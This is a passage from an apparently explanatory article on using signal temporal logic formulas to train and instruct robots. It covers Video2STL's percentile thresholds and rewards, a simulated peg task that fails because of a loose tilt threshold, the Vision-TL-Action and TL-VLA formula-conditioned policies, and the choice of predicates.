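F[0,H] (toward goal ∧ F[0,h₁] (at goal ∧ F[0,h₂] static)).

The cube has to make progress towards the target within H steps, arrive within another h₁ steps, and come to rest within h₂ steps after that.

Atasever and colleagues then divide the robot's successful attempts into two groups and use the larger, 70 per cent of the attempts, to set the thresholds and time limits. For a condition such as "the distance is at most δ", they set δ at a high percentile of the distances in these attempts, such as the 95th. For a lower limit, they use a low percentile. They avoid strict thresholds because a single brief deviation can make an "always" formula false.

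They test the formulas on the remaining 30 per cent of the attempts. They keep a formula only if the 10th percentile of its robustness is at least zero, which means that about nine in ten successful attempts satisfy it. They tested seven formulas for pushing a cube, and all seven passed. They also screened ten formulas that GPT-5.6 wrote for a four-legged robot from a video of a dog on a treadmill, and a similar test rejected six of them.

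The method needs successful attempts to set its thresholds, although the robot doesn't imitate the actions in those attempts. It therefore suits a robot that can already do the task in some way, or a simulator in which another method has solved the task.

### Two rewards and a smoother minimum

Long formulas give little feedback early in an attempt, so Video2STL trains the robot with two rewards. The first covers formulas that a program can evaluate over a short window of recent steps. If ρᵢ is the robustness of formula i and sᵢ is a typical size for it, the reward is the average of

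tanh(ρᵢ / sᵢ)

over these formulas. The function tanh keeps each value between −1 and 1, and dividing by sᵢ keeps the choice of units from deciding which formula matters most.

The second reward follows one long formula through its K stages. If b_t is the largest number of stages that the robot has completed in order and on time by step t, the reward is

(b_t − b_{t−1}) / K.

In a task with three stages, the robot earns a third of a point the first time it completes each stage. It earns nothing more for pushing the cube off the target and back. The four-legged robot received only the first kind of reward, because a steady gait has no final stage.

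Atasever and colleagues also kept the smooth minimum from being positive when the robot has broken a rule. Suppose a formula requires three margins to be positive and their values are −0.1, 2 and 2. The true minimum is −0.1, so the formula is false. The usual smooth minimum, with β = 1, is about 0.31, which would indicate that the formula is true. Their version averages only the negative margins if there are any, which gives −0.1 here. If all the margins are positive, it averages all of them. The sign always agrees with the original formula.

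### How a loose threshold made a peg fall

Atasever and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 128 trials per task. They compared it with the simulator's built-in reward and with Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward as code. Each cell shows how often the robot succeeded at some point in an attempt, then how often it ended in success.

| Task | Video2STL | Built-in reward | Text2Reward |
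|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one cube on another | 98% / 95% | 73% / 52% | 98% / 96% |
| Put a sphere in its place | 91% / 75% | 55% / 55% | Not solved |
| Stand a peg upright | 59% / 5% | 98% / 47% | 97% / 50% |
| Average, including pushing a cube | 85.8% / 67.0% | 81.5% / 59.5% | 65.0% / 42.3% |

Video2STL had the best averages despite doing far worse than the others on the peg. The simulator counts the peg as standing if it is upright near the table, even if the gripper is still holding it. In the video, the person let go of the peg and it stayed upright, so the formulas also required the peg to stay upright after release. This made the task harder, but closer to what the person had shown.

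The failure occurred because the program counted the peg as upright up to a tilt of 15.9 degrees, but the peg falls over at 11.8 degrees. The robot could therefore let go of a peg leaning by 14 degrees, and the peg would fall. The percentile method measures how far the peg leaned in successful attempts, which isn't the same as how far it can lean without support. A more tolerant threshold keeps brief deviations from violating a formula, but here it also removed a distinction the task depended on, between a peg that can stand on its own and one that will fall.

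During training, these policies received object positions from the simulator instead of camera images, and the program computed predicates such as "near" from the same coordinates. The experiments therefore test the formulas and their thresholds, but not whether a robot can read the predicates from images.

The four-legged robot had complete success at all nine walking speeds with formulas from either GPT-5.6 or Qwen. Text2Reward did equally well and used much less energy at low speeds. With formulas from Gemini, the robot met the speed target in only 25 per cent of trials at the slowest speed and never at the three fastest. The numerical settings also differed, so this doesn't show that Gemini's formulas alone caused the failures.

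### Giving the formula to the policy

*Vision-TL-Action* and TL-VLA have no thresholds for their predicates because they never compute a truth value while acting. Zezhi Liu is the first author of both papers. The earlier one, *Vision-TL-Action* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), represents an STL formula as a graph with a node for each operator and predicate. A node for "reach object 2" includes the object's number but not its position. Attention layers let each node draw on features from every part of the camera images, and the network uses the combined result to generate a complete trajectory.

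To teach the network which object each predicate refers to, they added a training penalty,

−log(share of the node's attention that falls on the right object).

The penalty is zero if all the attention is on the correct part of the image, and it grows as attention moves elsewhere. The objects' positions are needed only during this training.

For a simulated robot arm, the system generated 1,024 trajectories per task, and a task counted as solved if at least one satisfied the formula. The system solved 67 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 59 per cent for a version that received the objects' exact positions. With one trajectory per task, the figures were 3.4 and 4.7 per cent. A robot would need a way to choose the right trajectory from the 1,024, so the higher scores don't show that it could do the tasks. In the experiment, a program made that choice using the objects' exact positions,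 which the system was supposed to work without.

Liu and colleagues also checked how much the system relied on the images. With blank images, it still solved 23 per cent of the arm tasks, compared with 66 per cent for the same trained network with normal images. The images mattered, but the system could solve some tasks without them if it generated enough varied trajectories. Even with the training penalty, the correct object received more attention than the others only 34 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent in a second test, in which a simulated ant walked through a maze, but that test used colour-coded maps instead of camera views.

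TL-VLA applies the idea to a policy that observes the scene repeatedly as it acts. In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced a VLA's written instruction with a formula graph. They first trained the network on robot data to predict actions and to relate each formula to written instructions for the same task. The table shows the average number of tasks the robot completed in CALVIN's chains of five, depending on the network's earlier training.

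| Earlier training | Written instruction | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| General images and text only | 3.485 | 2.685 |
| Predicting robot actions as well | 3.610 | 3.578 |
| Relating formulas to instructions as well | Not tested | 3.800 |

Without robot training, the formula did much worse than plain language, as expected for a network that had learned from ordinary text. Training on robot actions nearly closed the gap. The special training then put the formula ahead, but no policy with written instructions received equivalent training. CALVIN also presents only one task at a time, so the formulas had little task order to express.

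In LIBERO-Mem, the robot receives the whole task at once. TL-VLA succeeded in 65.0 per cent of 200 trials, compared with 45.0 per cent for a policy given written instructions. Again, only TL-VLA had the special training, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the formula. The largest gains came from two tasks in which the robot rearranges bowls, using an empty plate as a temporary place. Success rose from 5 to 60 per cent in one and from 0 to 55 per cent in the other. The formula listed the moves in order, while the written instruction could leave the order implicit. A more detailed sentence might have produced some of the same improvement.

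TL-VLA has no memory of earlier frames. It can still follow the order of the bowls because their positions show which moves the robot has made. It couldn't count identical button presses that way, even if the formula specified the number.

Liu and colleagues also did not test whether a person's request could be turned into a suitable formula. A program built the formulas from the benchmarks' task descriptions and, where available, their machine-readable goals. They ran all the experiments in simulation and trained each policy in a single run.

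Leaving out truth values also makes failures harder to diagnose. STeP can report which constraint failed and replan. If TL-VLA puts a bowl on the wrong plate, it produces no number that shows whether it misread the scene or moved badly. Quartey's third system, PACTS, is a compromise. Its policy predicts both its actions and which predicates they will make true, and a planner uses the predicate predictions to monitor progress and recover from failures.

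### Who chooses the predicates

Most systems, like STeP, use a fixed list of predicates, which lets programmers check each one in advance. But a VLM may replace a missing concept with the nearest one on the list. If a person strokes a cat gently and the list contains only "near" and "engaged", the resulting formula could permit a slap.

Video2STL tries to make such gaps visible. Its instructions for the arm tasks forbid the VLM to invent predicates and tell it to report important concepts that the vocabulary can't express and rate their importance. A person can then add the missing predicate to the vocabulary, but it is only useful if the program can compute it. In the walking experiments, GPT-5.6 wrote a formula with "periodic leg motion", which was in the vocabulary, but Atasever and colleagues had to discard the formula because their program couldn't compute that predicate.

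Other systems let a model propose new predicates. According to Liu and colleagues, pix2pred selects from predicates that a VLM has proposed and uses them to learn a world model from demonstrations. *VisualPredicator* (2024) writes new predicates as short programs that can query a VLM. Both approaches reduce the work of preparing a robot for an unfamiliar task.

Predicates that are useful for planning may not be the ones a person cares about, though. "The gripper is holding the cup" is useful to a planner because it determines what the robot can do next. "The cup is level" may not affect what the robot can do next if the cup is only half full, so a method that keeps only the predicates it needs for planning could drop it, even if the person wanted the cup level.

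A person can catch some of these omissions by checking the formula. LIMP shows the user its translation of the instruction and the objects it matched to each name, so a missing rule or the wrong cup is easy to find. A bad threshold is much harder to notice. For example, "upright" in the peg formula looks correct unless the user also checks the angle it allows.
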